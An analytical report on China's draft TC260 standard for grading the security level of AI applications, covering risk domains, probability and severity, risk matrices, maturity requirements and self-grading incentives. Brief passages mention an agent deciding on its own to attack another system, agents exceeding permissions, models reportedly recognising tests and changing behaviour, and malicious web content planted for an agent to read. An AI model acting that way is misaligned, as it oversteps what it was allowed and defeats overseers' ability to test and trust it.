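**AI-driven cyberattack.** The use of AI to attack computers has been listed as a risk since version 1.0, so the draft very likely includes it. In version 3.0, TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system to complete it. A company that relied only on a list of human attackers' methods would miss this risk. TC260 also warns that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt.

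Until the drafters revise the text, a company could use version 3.0 to check for risks that the July appendix leaves out.

### A deepfake that touches several domains

Suppose a fraudster joins a video call with a company's finance clerk, using an AI video tool to look and sound like her director. The fraudster asks her to transfer 2 million yuan to a new supplier, and she does. The fraudster then uses the same fake face to get past a bank's identity check and open an account for the money.

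| Domain | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Cyber systems | The fake face defeats the bank's identity check |
| Information | A false video passes as a real one |
| The physical world | The company loses money, if the domain includes property |
| Cognition | The fraudster exploits the clerk's trust in a familiar face |
| Ethics | The fraudster uses the director's likeness without consent |

The framework does not make clear which domain is the main one. In version 1.0, TC260 listed misleading people and defeating face or voice checks as a single item under cyberspace risks. The draft seems to have split cyberspace risks into two domains, so that item could now belong to either.

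Under the highest-level rule, only the most serious result determines the security level, so the overlap between domains may not affect it. If the maker of the video tool judged the risk to be major for cyber systems, relatively serious for cognition and general for information, the tool's level would be major. It would still be major if the company had recorded the fraud only under cyber systems.

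The overlap does matter if a company ends its analysis too early. The maker of the video tool might record "misleading content" under the information domain, give it a mild rating and never consider the stolen money. To avoid this, it should trace the fraud to its last consequence and check that consequence against every domain.

It also matters for choosing safeguards, because each tends to address only part of the problem. A label on AI-generated video might warn the clerk, though a fraudster will try to remove it. A rule that staff must phone the director before any large transfer would protect the company even if the fake were perfect, but would not protect the bank's identity check. China Daily (2025) reports that version 2.0 recommends deepfake detection tools in settings such as government disclosure and the collection of judicial evidence. A bank that verifies customers by video has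 a similar need.

The same fraud also involves two applications with different owners. It is a misuse of the video tool and, if the bank's identity check uses AI, an attack on the bank's system. The toolmaker and the bank should both include it in their assessments, since neither can rely on the other to prevent it.

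## How the security level is set

Grading turns a company's list of risks into a single security level. China Briefing describes it as "a comprehensive assessment" of how probable the risks are and how severe their impact would be, with the highest and strictest applicable standard deciding the overall level. That amounts to four steps:

1. List the application's risks, using its classification and the five domains.
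2. Judge how probable and how severe each risk is.
3. Combine the two judgments into a level for that risk.
4. Give the application the highest of those levels.

This account of the third step is partly a reconstruction. A company could conceivably judge probability and severity once for the whole application, but that would produce only one result, and the highest-level rule would be unnecessary.

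The published summaries of the draft do not include its criteria for probability, severity or each level. The January general principles do not supply these criteria either. TC260 tells companies there to settle the level by 综合研判, roughly "overall judgment", based on the risks they have identified, the scenario and the intelligence level. That wording allows a scoring table but does not require one. Without a table, two careful companies could give the same product different levels, and nobody could show that either was wrong.

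### The names of the levels

The Chinese names below come from the general principles. SESEC translated what appear to be the same five levels when it summarised version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

| Chinese | China Briefing | SESEC |
|---|---|---|
| 低 | Low | Low |
| 一般 | General | Moderate |
| 较大 | Relatively serious | Considerable |
| 重大 | Major | Major |
| 特别重大 | Extraordinarily major | Extremely serious |

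"General" is the least helpful of the translations. The Chinese word means "ordinary", and a general risk is one step above low.

The names of the top four levels also appear in the State Council's 2007 regulations on workplace accidents. Under those regulations, an accident that kills 30 or more people is extraordinarily major, one that kills 10 to 29 is major, one that kills 3 to 9 is relatively serious, and one that kills fewer than 3 is general. There is no sign that TC260 borrowed these thresholds, and they would be little use for a privacy leak or a manipulative companion app. They also measure accidents that have already happened, while a security level concerns what might happen. If TC260 did have them in mind, the death of one patient would rank as general, the lowest of the four, which is lower than most readers would expect.

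### Putting severity and probability into words

YD/T 7173-2026, a Chinese industry standard on AI risk management that takes effect on 1 November 2026, sets four risk grades, from low to severe, based on the extent of the impact. According to Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026), a small loss of property or reputation is a low risk, while halting an organisation's key business or leaking its key data is a severe one. These examples all concern harm to organisations, so they would not help a hospital grade harm to a patient.

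Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written criteria for harm to the public. Its *Risk consequence guidance table* rates a technical fault as insignificant if it briefly inconveniences people without keeping anyone from a public service. A problem is minor if some people have difficulty getting the service but the problem is limited and reversible. An official can compare a real case with descriptions like these. CSET's experiment on classifying autonomy also favoured descriptive names over low, medium and high.

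Many risks are hard to grade because they have more than one possible outcome. A warehouse robot that runs into someone might bruise them, break their leg or kill them. If the company records only the most likely outcome, it will grade the collision as a bruise, but recording only the worst outcome would mean grading every heavy machine as lethal.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* presents a survey that asked experts to spread their probabilities across five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks, with and without measures to reduce them. If a risk could lead to a bruise, a broken leg or a death, a company could similarly grade each outcome separately and keep the highest result.

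### Where scale comes in

Scale is a more explicit factor in TC260's framework than in the summaries of the draft. Version 1.0 of the framework contained only the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC, version 2.0 added the five levels, along with principles for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use.

Version 3.0 also has an appendix on grading principles, and its main text keeps the same three factors. TC260 leaves the list open with the word 等 ("etc.") and says that the response should match the grade. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state media outlet 央广网, describes the new version as putting more stress on grading and on fitting measures to the level of risk. It is unconfirmed whether the new appendix keeps the five levels, but a change would be surprising so soon after TC260 used them in both the general principles and the draft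 standard.

The draft standard classifies applications by scenario, intelligence and task. The framework also uses scenario and intelligence, but its third factor is scale, which China Briefing's account of the standard does not mention. The most likely explanation is that scale comes in through severity, since a fault that reaches more people does more damage. If so, the two methods fit together fairly well, because the scenario and intelligence level also help a company estimate probability and severity.

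Scale could also affect the security level through probability. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A small bank with 200 conversations a day would have about a 52% chance of at least one such answer in a year, while a national bank with 200,000 a day would have about two every day. The draft needs to specify whether probability means the chance per conversation, which is the same for both banks, or the chance per year, which is much higher for the national bank. Otherwise, companies will pick the measure that suits them.

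The national bank could count its scale twice by rating the harm as both near certain and severe because it has so many customers. It can avoid this by grading either a single harmful answer, in which case scale affects only the probability, or a year's harmful answers together, in which case scale affects only the severity.

Some methods score scale separately. 贾堃 and colleagues sort the risks of large language models into high, medium and low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security. The original DREAD scores a threat on its damage, how reliably an attacker can repeat it, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover.

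Whichever route the draft takes, an application could rise a level just by becoming popular, without any change to its code. The general principles allow for this indirectly. When the scale of a service changes markedly, the company tests whether its safety design still works. If it doesn't, the company returns to the planning stage, where grading takes place.

### Combining the two

The usual tool for turning probability and severity into one result is a risk matrix, a grid with one of them on each side. The Australian government's, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, is typical. It has five steps of severity, five of probability (rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain) and three results. This condensed version shows which probabilities lead to each result:

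| Severity of the harm | Low if it is | Medium if it is | High if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Possible or rarer | Likely or almost certain | (never High) |
| Minor | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more probable | (never High) |
| Moderate | Rare | Anything from unlikely to likely | Almost certain |
| Major | (never Low) | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more probable |
| Severe | (never Low) | Rare | Unlikely or more probable |

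An official reads the result from a grid, where the row for severity meets the column for probability. TC260 may use such a grid with five results instead of three, a list of conditions for each level, or neither.

### Three applications graded

The table below grades two risks each for the bank's chatbot, the hospital's diagnostic tool and the logistics firm's warehouse agent, which were classified earlier. The grades are illustrative, with invented numbers and levels based on ordinary judgment, and TC260's criteria could produce different grades.

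| Application | Risk | Probability in a year | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chatbot | It quotes a wrong fee | Almost certain | Small losses the bank can refund | Low or general |
| Bank chatbot | An attacker gets it to send customers to a fake login page | Rare | A few customers lose their savings | General |
| Diagnostic tool | It suggests a wrong diagnosis and the doctor agrees | Possible | One patient dies or suffers lasting harm | Relatively serious |
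| Diagnostic tool | It puts urgent scans at the back of the queue | Almost certain; about ten scans | Several patients could die or suffer lasting harm | Major |
| Warehouse agent | It sends a robot into a worker | Unlikely | One worker dies or suffers lasting harm | Relatively serious |
| Warehouse agent | A fault spreads through all the robots | Rare | Several workers are hurt | Relatively serious |

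The chatbot comes out as general, the diagnostic tool as major and the warehouse agent as relatively serious.

The chatbot's grade is the easiest to defend. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the EU's AI Act, similarly puts customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risk. Someone could still argue for low, on the grounds that fake login pages are a problem for every bank, with or without a chatbot. China Briefing's phrase "highest and strictest" may also mean that such borderline cases go up a level.

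The hospital's result comes entirely from the queue. If the hospital had graded only the tool's main job, advising doctors, the result would have been only "relatively serious".

The warehouse agent is by far the most autonomous of the three, but it ranks below the hospital tool, which mostly gives advice, because fewer people are exposed to it. The agent works on a closed site with perhaps 30 workers, who have an emergency stop within reach, while thousands of patients a year pass through the hospital's queue. If the same agent ran 300 warehouses, one faulty update could injure people at many sites on the same morning, and "major" would be the better grade.

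Anyone who applied the thresholds for workplace accidents would put several of these risks lower, because one death would then be general.

### Whether human approval lowers a level

The hospital wants to lower its tool's security level from major. The obvious change is to have a radiographer approve the queue order before it takes effect.

Suppose the radiographer catches eight of the ten urgent scans misplaced each year. Some patients may live because of it, but two urgent scans a year would still go to the back of the queue, and the consequences for those two patients would be as bad as before. The level would probably stay the same, because an event that happens twice a year is almost certain to happen in a given year.

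A time limit might do more to lower the grade. If the hospital ensured that no scan waited longer than an hour, the tool would still misplace as many scans, but each mistake would delay a scan by at most an hour. An hour matters a great deal for some conditions, so the hospital would have to choose the limit carefully. If it chose well, the queue risk could fall to general. The application as a whole would fall only to relatively serious, because the risk of a wrong diagnosis would remain and would now set the level.

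Approval tends to work better when the person giving it can see the mistake. If the bank connected its chatbot to the payments system, an employee who had to confirm each transfer would see the amount and the payee's name, and could stop most of the wrong ones. The June guide for AI assistants follows this logic. 新华网 reports that it calls for human review of high-risk operations in general, in addition to the specific rule for funds. Mistakes are much harder for a radiographer to spot in a list of 300 scans. The hospital should test how many misplaced scans its staff catch before it claims credit for their review.

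### The highest-level rule and its arithmetic

If an application has *n* risks with levels *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the highest-level rule gives it the level

*L* = max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ).

Taking the maximum risk score prevents minor risks from diluting a serious one. Under an average, a company could lower a lethal application's score by listing 19 trivial risks beside the lethal one.

For the same reason, the rule does not account for how risks add up. Suppose one application has a single risk with a 1% chance each year of badly injuring someone, and another has 30 such risks, all independent. The chance that at least one of the 30 happens in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If a 1% chance is rated relatively serious, both applications are rated relatively serious, and removing 29 of the second application's risks would not lower its level.

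The rule also gives companies an incentive to split one risk into several. If there is a 10% chance each year that a robot injures a worker somewhere in a warehouse, the firm could divide the site into ten zones and list ten risks of about 1% each. Each listed risk is less likely than the original, so each may get a lower level. If they all do, the overall level, which is the highest of the ten, also falls, even though the warehouse is just as dangerous as before. Fixed wording for each risk would make this harder, and the detailed lists in the draft's appendix may provide it.

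Mistakes can also make the final level too high. Suppose a company makes 20 independent judgments, each with a 5% chance of being too high, and one such error is enough to raise the final level. The chance that none is too high is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the company has about a 64% chance of over-grading its application. With 40 judgments, that chance rises to about 87%, so a more thorough company would tend to get a worse grade.

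Those figures are close to a worst case. The judgments will rarely be independent, because the same few people make all of them, and an overly cautious team will tend to overestimate throughout. An overestimate also matters only if it exceeds the highest true risk level. When the hospital's tool is already at major, misjudging a low risk as general changes nothing. If only five of the 20 judgments could affect the result, the chance of over-grading drops to about 23%. The problem is worst for harmless applications with long lists of risks, where almost any overestimate raises the final level.

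Under-grading is less likely, because the company would have to underestimate every risk at the top level. If each such risk has a 5% chance of being underestimated and the errors are independent, the chance of under-grading is 5% with one top-level risk and 0.25% with two. The rule therefore favours caution, which is defensible when the alternative is to miss something lethal. A sensible company would have a second person re-examine the risks that set the level, since errors in the other ratings usually don't change it. That person should also check the risks rated just below that level, because otherwise the review can only lower it.

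### The case against risk matrices

If the draft does use a matrix, the long-running argument over risk matrices will apply to it. The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, whose mathematical analysis found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Cox also pointed out that users have to interpret the categories themselves, so two people may rate the same pair of risks in opposite orders.

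The Australian matrix illustrates both mathematical problems. It gives the same rating, Medium, to an almost certain but insignificant harm, such as a typing error in a letter, and to a rare but severe one.

The matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, as an example with invented ranges shows. Suppose "unlikely" means a 1% to 10% chance in a year, "possible" means 10% to 50%, and "major" means a loss of 10 million to 100 million yuan. A risk with an 11% chance of costing 11 million yuan is possible and major, so it rates High. A risk with a 9% chance of costing 90 million yuan is unlikely and major, so it rates Medium, even though its average yearly loss is about 8.1 million yuan, nearly seven times the first risk's 1.2 million.

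Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. They can lead to decisions about such risks that are worse than random. Many AI applications fit this pattern, such as a chatbot that often makes small mistakes and might, on rare occasions, contribute to a disaster.

Defenders of matrices can reply that most companies have nothing better. Cox's examples assume that each hazard has a true frequency and severity. A firm that launched its product last month knows neither, but it can still judge that a collision is unlikely and would be severe. A matrix also takes an afternoon instead of a month, and it leaves a record that others can dispute. For example, critics of a hospital who know of three cases last year can challenge its rating of "possible", even though they may not be able to challenge "major" directly. Combined with a highest-level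 rule, a matrix is also cautious.

The criticism is very serious if a company uses the levels to decide which risks to fix first, because that requires ranking them accurately. It matters less for sorting applications into five broad groups, since a matrix will usually separate a chatbot that quotes fees from a system that prioritizes emergency patients. Most errors will occur near the boundaries between levels. TC260 could reduce them by publishing numerical ranges for its categories, and companies with good data could calculate the expected loss as a check.

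### Harms that are rare or have never happened

The probability of harm is hard to judge, partly because a clean record proves less than it seems to. If the warehouse agent has run for *n* hours without injuring anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence (statisticians call this the "rule of three"). After 10,000 clean hours, that is three injuries per 10,000 hours. A warehouse that operates 6,000 hours a year could therefore still expect nearly two injuries a year, which is too many to call injury "unlikely".

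When there are too few accidents to count, engineers often estimate how likely each step leading to one is. For example, the agent might route a robot into an occupied aisle once in 1,000 hours, the robot's sensor might miss the worker one time in 100, and the worker might fail to get clear one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one injury in a million hours. But the steps may have a common cause. If the agent makes its error because sunlight confuses its camera, and the same sunlight blinds the robot's sensor, the sensor misses the worker every time and the rate rises to one injury in 10,000 hours. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

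Past frequency is a poor guide to the likelihood of deliberate attacks, because attackers change their methods when they find a better one. The ease of an attack, which DREAD scores, is a better guide to next year's attacks than the number of past ones.

None of these methods works well for loss of control over an AI system. There are no recorded full-scale cases to count, and nobody knows all the steps that would lead to one. Tests are weaker evidence than usual because some models have reportedly recognised a test and changed their behaviour, according to reports cited in TC260's own framework. Expert surveys like the one MIT presents produce numbers, but these are opinions about something the experts have never seen. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for active research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it does not consider the matter settled.

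One response is to limit how far low probability can lower a rating. In the Australian matrix, a severe harm never rates below Medium, however rare it is. A stricter version would ignore probability and grade such harms by severity alone. Taken literally, that would rate almost every application extraordinarily major, because someone can imagine a way for any product to lead to a catastrophe.

A more workable test is whether the application has a concrete route to the harm. An agent with access to a bank's servers has such a route, while a chatbot that can only reply to messages does not. The bank cannot meaningfully estimate the probability of harm from either system, but it can compare their permissions and give the agent the higher level.

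## What a security level leads to

The draft standard describes how to assign a security level to an AI application. China Briefing's summary mentions no safeguards that a company must adopt once its application has a level. Any consequences have to come from other documents, most of which were also unfinished in 2026. The main documents are TC260's general principles for AI application security, a set of sector documents, and a planned mandatory standard for AI agents.

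### What changes with the level

The general principles, which TC260 released as a draft practice guide in January 2026, cover the whole life of an application, from planning to retirement. Companies grade an application during planning. They first consider whether it is worth having, then identify its risks and assign one of the five levels, for which the guide refers them to the national standard on classification and grading. After that, they assess the organisations involved, choose safeguards and name the person with primary responsibility for security.

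The only explicit consequence of the security level in this sequence is that every organisation building or operating the application needs a capability maturity level at least as high. The maturity level rates how well an organisation can manage AI security.

In the guide's detailed steps, TC260 tells companies to choose safeguards according to the scenario, the identified risks and the maturity of the organisations. It does not list the level as a factor, although "graded protection" is one of the guide's basic principles. Many safeguards apply to every application, including planning for a one-click takeover by a human, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. Others depend on where the software runs. An application in a public cloud needs encrypted data and isolated computing, while one on a user's phone should in principle keep the user's data on the phone.

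Where people's physical safety is at stake, TC260 also encourages companies to arrange in advance for unconditional relief after serious accidents. If a warehouse robot crushed a worker's leg, the logistics firm would pay for immediate help without waiting to find out whose fault it was. This too applies at every level.

Under the January text, the level mostly determines who may build and run an application, with less effect on what the application must include.

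### Matching the organisation to the application

Suppose the security levels are numbered from 1 (low) to 5 (extraordinarily major), and maturity levels run from 1 to 5 as well. If an application has level *L* and the organisations involved have maturity levels *M*₁ to *M*ₖ, the condition is

min(*M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₖ) ≥ *L*.

*L* is the highest of the application's risk levels, so even the least capable organisation must be able to handle the most serious risk.

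The hospital's diagnostic tool was graded major, or level 4, because it sorts unread scans and could put urgent ones at the back of the queue. Suppose the company that trained the underlying model has maturity level 5, the software firm that adapted it has level 4, and the hospital that runs the tool has level 3. The hospital is one level short, and the model developer's extra level does not make up for it.

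TC260 gives two remedies. The hospital could raise its own maturity to level 4 before launch, or it could hand the running of the tool to a more capable organisation, which would also need level 4. Each organisation is judged only on the stages it takes part in, so the hospital would have to show that it can operate, monitor and retire the tool safely, but not that it can train models.

A third option is to lower the level. Removing the queue function would reduce the actual risk. The remaining risk of a wrong diagnosis would set the level at 3, or relatively serious, and the hospital would qualify as it is. Adding safeguards may not lower the level, because companies following the January guide set the level first and choose safeguards afterwards. That order suggests that the level describes the application before any added protection. If so, having a radiographer check the queue would make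 the tool safer without changing its level. The draft standard may treat safeguards differently.

TC260 defines builders broadly enough to include anyone who creates or adjusts a model. A model developer would therefore need a maturity level that matches the riskiest application in which its model is used, even if it doesn't know about that application. This requirement would be very hard to apply to models that anyone can download. A hospital would struggle to send assessors to a foreign developer that published its model two years ago, and replacing that developer means switching to another model. TC260 separately asks for security audits of the code and frameworks in open-source components, but does not explain whether an audit can substitute for the developer's maturity rating.

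The guide treats companies that only supply data as a separate group and doesn't require maturity ratings for them or for users. This leaves a gap, because poisoned data from a careless supplier can harm a model however capable its builder is. TC260 addresses that danger by having the builder check its data sources.

The case for matching is that the same product is more dangerous when its operator is careless. An experienced operator will notice when a tool starts to misplace scans, but an inexperienced one may not find out until a patient has been harmed. The case against is mainly about the effect on small organisations. A county hospital with two radiologists probably needs more help with its scans than a large city hospital does, but is much less likely to reach level 4. If it cannot pay someone else to run the tool, the rule denies the tool to patients who might have gained most from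 it. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often small hospitals would misuse the tool and how long their patients wait without it.

### The missing maturity standard

The comparison works only if the two scales are compatible. That is hard to judge because TC260 refers to a national standard on AI security capability maturity without giving its number, and no text of that standard had been found by early December 2026.

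The nearest existing model is GB/T 37988, on data security. Its 2019 edition has five maturity levels: informal, planned and tracked, fully defined, quantitatively controlled, and continuously optimised. If the AI standard resembles it, all staff at a level 3 hospital would follow written procedures for dealing with the tool's mistakes. To reach level 4, the hospital would also have to measure how well the procedures work, for example by counting the misplaced scans its staff catch each month.

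TC260 is now revising the data security model. USITO (2026), in a notice about seven draft standards, lists a new version among those open for comment from 26 August to 25 October. (That window is exactly 60 days, which is further evidence that the deadline for the grading standard was 13 September 2026 and not 2027.)

The two standards alone don't show that maturity level 4 is the right requirement for a major risk, because the risk level and the maturity level measure different things, even though both are 4. Showing this would take evidence that organisations at maturity level 4 keep such applications safe and that those at level 3 don't.

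No final version of the general principles had turned up by early December either. But the January text also cites a guide on using AI safely, with a placeholder for its number, and USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports that such a guide, for individual users, was released on 24 August. One guess at the reason for the difference is that the guide can stand alone, while the general principles rely on two national standards that TC260 has not finished.

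### When a company has to look again

China Briefing refers to "dynamic reassessment", which would make grading a continuing process, but does not list the events that would trigger a reassessment. The January guide has a fairly detailed scheme.

| What happens | What the company does | Does it grade again? |
|---|---|---|
| A year passes, or monitoring finds a small change in risk | Repeats the safety tests and makes adjustments; updates its requirements if there is a new kind of risk | Not required |
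| A major incident | Tests whether the safety design still works | Only if the design fails |
| A marked change in scenario, intelligence or scale | Tests whether the safety design still works | Only if the design fails |

If an application narrowly misses its target in a safety test, the company can tune the model and repeat the test. It has to redesign the application if the gap is large.

The order of steps in the bottom two rows is a weakness. If the logistics firm expands its warehouse agent from one site to 300, the growth in scale triggers a test. If the agent still steers robots around people as well as before, it passes, and under the January text the firm can stop there. But at that scale the agent's level should probably be major instead of relatively serious, and the firm should need a higher maturity level to run it. The test can't show this because it measures only whether the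 safeguards work, not how much depends on them.

An appendix to the guide partly helps by allowing a company to return to planning whenever it discovers a new major risk, but it does not require the company to do so. A simpler fix would be to repeat the grading after every marked change and then test against the new level, since grading takes little work compared with testing 300 warehouses.

Yearly tests may also be too infrequent for products that change often. A supplier that updates its model every month would release a dozen versions between tests, and might consider none of the updates a marked change.

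### What the sector documents add

TC260 planned the January guide as the general part of a series. Companies are supposed to follow the general guide first and then the document for their own field.

TC260 is preparing two kinds of sector document, and it is unclear how they relate. In June 2026 it released draft practice guides for healthcare and education, with comments due by 24 June. In July its AI security working group voted on six guiding technical documents, which cover those two fields and four others. 每日新闻摘录 reports that members refined the provisions to suit each field's settings, risks and regulatory needs, but gives no examples. The six may be more formal versions of the practice guides. However, China Briefing mentions calls in July for organisations to help draft sector documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting. It would be odd to seek help drafting texts that were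 already going to a vote, so there may be two sets.

Healthcare best shows what a sector document adds, because the contents of the June draft are partly known. LexisNexis reports that, under the draft, doctors must review and confirm AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans, considering factors such as the patient's medical history and lifestyle. Patients should be told how far AI is involved in their care, and they may refuse its use.

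For the hospital's diagnostic tool, the requirements would then come from two places:

- Under the general guide, the tool's level of major means that everyone who builds or runs it needs maturity level 4.
- Under the healthcare guide, a doctor confirms each diagnosis, and the hospital informs the patient and respects a refusal.

The second set of duties does not seem to depend on the level. A tool graded as general would need the same confirmation if it suggested diagnoses. A sector rule therefore adds duties based on the kind of activity, in addition to those based on the degree of risk.

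The healthcare rules also fit this tool imperfectly. The tool is graded major because it orders the queue, and a queue order is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment plan. As LexisNexis describes them, the rules would require a doctor to check the tool's less dangerous function but might not require a check of the queue, which is more dangerous. The right to refuse is also hard to apply to a queue. Staff could place one patient's scan by hand, but that patient's wait would still depend on where the tool had put everyone else.

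Other authorities are writing their own rules for specific sectors. On 27 August 2026 the science ministry published ethics guidance on AI research in medical imaging, as 刘垠 (2026) reports in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*. The guidance calls for developers to check that an algorithm's results hold up across different machines, hospitals and groups of patients. This test is much more specific than anything in TC260's general guide. A tool trained on scans from one manufacturer's machines might pass a general reliability test and still miss tumours on another's. The national financial regulator has issued guidance on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, covering governance, data, computing power and risk control, according to 人民网's *金融人工智能如何释放潜能又守住底线* (2026).

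A hospital or bank could therefore have a single security level but three or four sets of requirements, only some of which refer to that level.

### The mandatory standard for agents

The planned standard on agents, by contrast, would be mandatory for companies. Its title translates roughly as "Basic Security Requirements for AI Agent Applications". 新华网's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the Standardization Administration of China approved the project in July under the number 20263116-Q-252, where Q marks a mandatory standard. The CAC is in charge of the project, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting together with a standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

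The standard is to cover agents offered to the public. The drafters want to turn broad safety limits into testable technical requirements. These would give regulators a legal basis for supervision and for deciding which products may enter the market. The drafters' concerns include leaked information, agents that exceed their permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that drift from what the user intended.

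Nothing in the report indicates that the requirements will vary with the five security levels. The word "basic" suggests a minimum for every agent the standard covers, and coverage depends on who uses the agent. If the bank's chatbot could move customers' money, it would be a public-facing agent and would probably have to comply. The warehouse agent serves only the logistics firm, so the standard probably wouldn't cover it, even though it can break someone's leg and has a higher security level than the original chatbot.

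TC260 has also started writing more detailed rules. On 29 July it published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026).

### Who grades

Developers and operators use the draft standard to grade their own AI applications, and TC260's January guide is also addressed to the organisations that use AI.

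It makes sense for the developer and the operator to set the level, because the developer knows how the system behaves in tests, and the operator knows who uses it and what it is connected to. An outside official with 5,000 applications to review would know neither. But a company that sets a high level has to raise its own maturity, find more capable partners or redesign the product, while a low level requires none of this. The developer and the operator can't be relied on to correct each other, because a low level makes the product easier for the developer to sell and for the operator to launch.

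Some companies will also assign the wrong level by mistake. 郭 and 冯 report that schools have no clear criteria for admitting AI products and no basis for assessing their risks, and that some schools have banned the products. Most schools also lack staff who can review AI-generated content. Such a school will tend to accept whatever level the supplier suggests.

Agents make it harder to decide whose judgment should count. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, the law professor 赵精武 (2026) notes that an agent can cause harm because a user gave it too many permissions or a third party planted malicious content on a web page it read. He argues that duties should follow each party's actual control over the risk. Applied to grading, this would make the developer responsible for assessing the model and the operator responsible for assessing permissions and scale. Neither the January guide nor the summaries of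 the draft standard explain whose level applies if the two disagree.

Several checks could make self-grading more reliable:

| Check | What it could catch | Is it in the texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Official review of the level, as in the multi-level protection scheme | A level that is too low, before launch | Not in the January guide or the summaries of the draft |
| Independent testing of the application | Safeguards that don't work | Encouraged in the January guide, but not required |
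| Outside assessment of the organisation | An inflated maturity level | Unknown without the maturity standard |
| Filing with a regulator | Unreported applications, and levels that look out of line | Planned for agents, with no known link to the five levels |
| A named responsible person and records of key decisions | Who made a bad choice, after an accident | Yes, in the January guide |

The only check the January guide clearly provides comes too late to prevent the first accident. It may still be a deterrent, since a manager named in the file has a personal reason to be careful.

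Independent testing is the check that TC260 comes closest to adding. The committee wants more testing to verify objectively how secure applications are, and offers the guide as a reference for regulators and outside testers. The June guide for AI assistants, for example, already includes methods for assessing a product's protection, which 新华网 lists as document review, configuration checks, penetration tests (simulated attacks) and tests of the business functions. But a tester could confirm that an application's safeguards work without confirming that its level is correct, so the warehouse agent at 300 sites would pass.

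Outside assessment of organisations has a precedent as well. In June 2026, the state evaluation centre 中国信息安全测评中心 published *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南*, which explains how firms can apply for the first level of the centre's qualification in AI security services. That scheme is for firms that sell security services, but a similar one could rate a hospital.

Using an outside assessor does not remove the incentive problem if the company being graded chooses and pays the assessor, because an assessor who often gave high levels might soon have fewer clients. China Briefing cites reported prices of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for help with registering a generative AI service, and expects a finished grading standard to create more such business.

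Spot checks by a regulator would avoid this without covering every application. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an honest level would cost a company 3 million yuan in improvements and being caught with a false one would cost it 20 million. A company that cares only about money will cheat if the chance of being caught is below 3/20, or 15%. Inspecting one application in 20 would not deter it, but inspecting one in five would if the inspectors reliably recognised a false level. Neither the January guide nor China Briefing's summary mentions any penalty for a wrong level. Without a penalty, inspections would not change the company's calculation, although it might still fear for its reputation.

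Stronger checks have drawn some official interest. 新华网's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) reports that Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, called in the summer of 2026 for a system to assess and certify agents, with high-risk ones managed by class and grade. More importantly, a new national plan for digital development under the 15th Five-Year Plan, which 赵精武 described on 4 December, calls for security risk assessments of AI applications in key fields. It also calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on users' devices, and services that imitate people.

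If regulators asked for the security level in those filings, they could compare similar products. If 40 hospitals filed tools that sort scans, and 37 reported the level as major and three as general, those three would be the obvious ones to inspect first. The comparison wouldn't help if all 40 had bought the tool from the same supplier and copied its suggested level.

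## How the scheme differs from other ways of grading AI

The draft standard most closely resembles China's existing multi-level protection scheme, which grades information systems. Under that scheme, organisations propose their own levels, and the police review every level except the lowest. Several newer schemes also give AI products a number or a category, but they measure other things.

| Scheme | What it grades | Who sets the grade | What follows | What a high grade means |
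|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standard | The overall risk of an AI application | Its developer or operator | Depends on other documents | The application could do great harm |
| Multi-level protection scheme | An information system, network or data resource | The operator, with outside review from Level 2 up | Legal duties, filing and testing | Damage to the system would hurt the public or the state |
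| YD/T 7173-2026 | Each risk of an AI system | The departments that build or use the system | The organisation deals with the risks it cannot accept | That one risk is severe |
| GB/Z 177-2026 | How intelligent a device is | Testers, at a company's request | A published result | The device is clever |
| June 2026 guide for AI assistants | How well protected an assistant is | Assessors who follow the guide's methods | Buyers can match the product to the risk | The assistant can withstand strong attacks |
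| EU AI Act | The legal category of an AI system | Its provider, under rules fixed in law | Anything from a ban to no new duties | The law restricts the system heavily |

### The multi-level protection scheme

TC260 also wrote the grading method for the classified protection of cybersecurity scheme. Code of China's *Information security technology-Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020), an English version of the method's opening pages, lists it as GB/T 22240-2020, effective 1 November 2020.

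To grade a system, the operator imagines that someone has damaged it, shut it down, or stolen or altered its data, then works out whose interests would suffer and how badly. The interests fall into three groups: those of individual citizens and organisations, those of the public, and those of national security. The harm to these interests can be ordinary, serious or particularly serious.

国家广播电视总局's *广播电视网络安全等级保护定级指南* (2020), the broadcasting regulator's guide to applying the method, includes a grid that combines the two answers. Ordinary damage to private interests gives Level 1, and the level rises by one for each step up in either the interests or the damage. Serious damage to the public interest therefore gives Level 3, and particularly serious damage to national security gives Level 5. The one exception is that particularly serious damage to private interests stays at Level 2, so a failure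 that harms only a person or a company can't be graded any higher.

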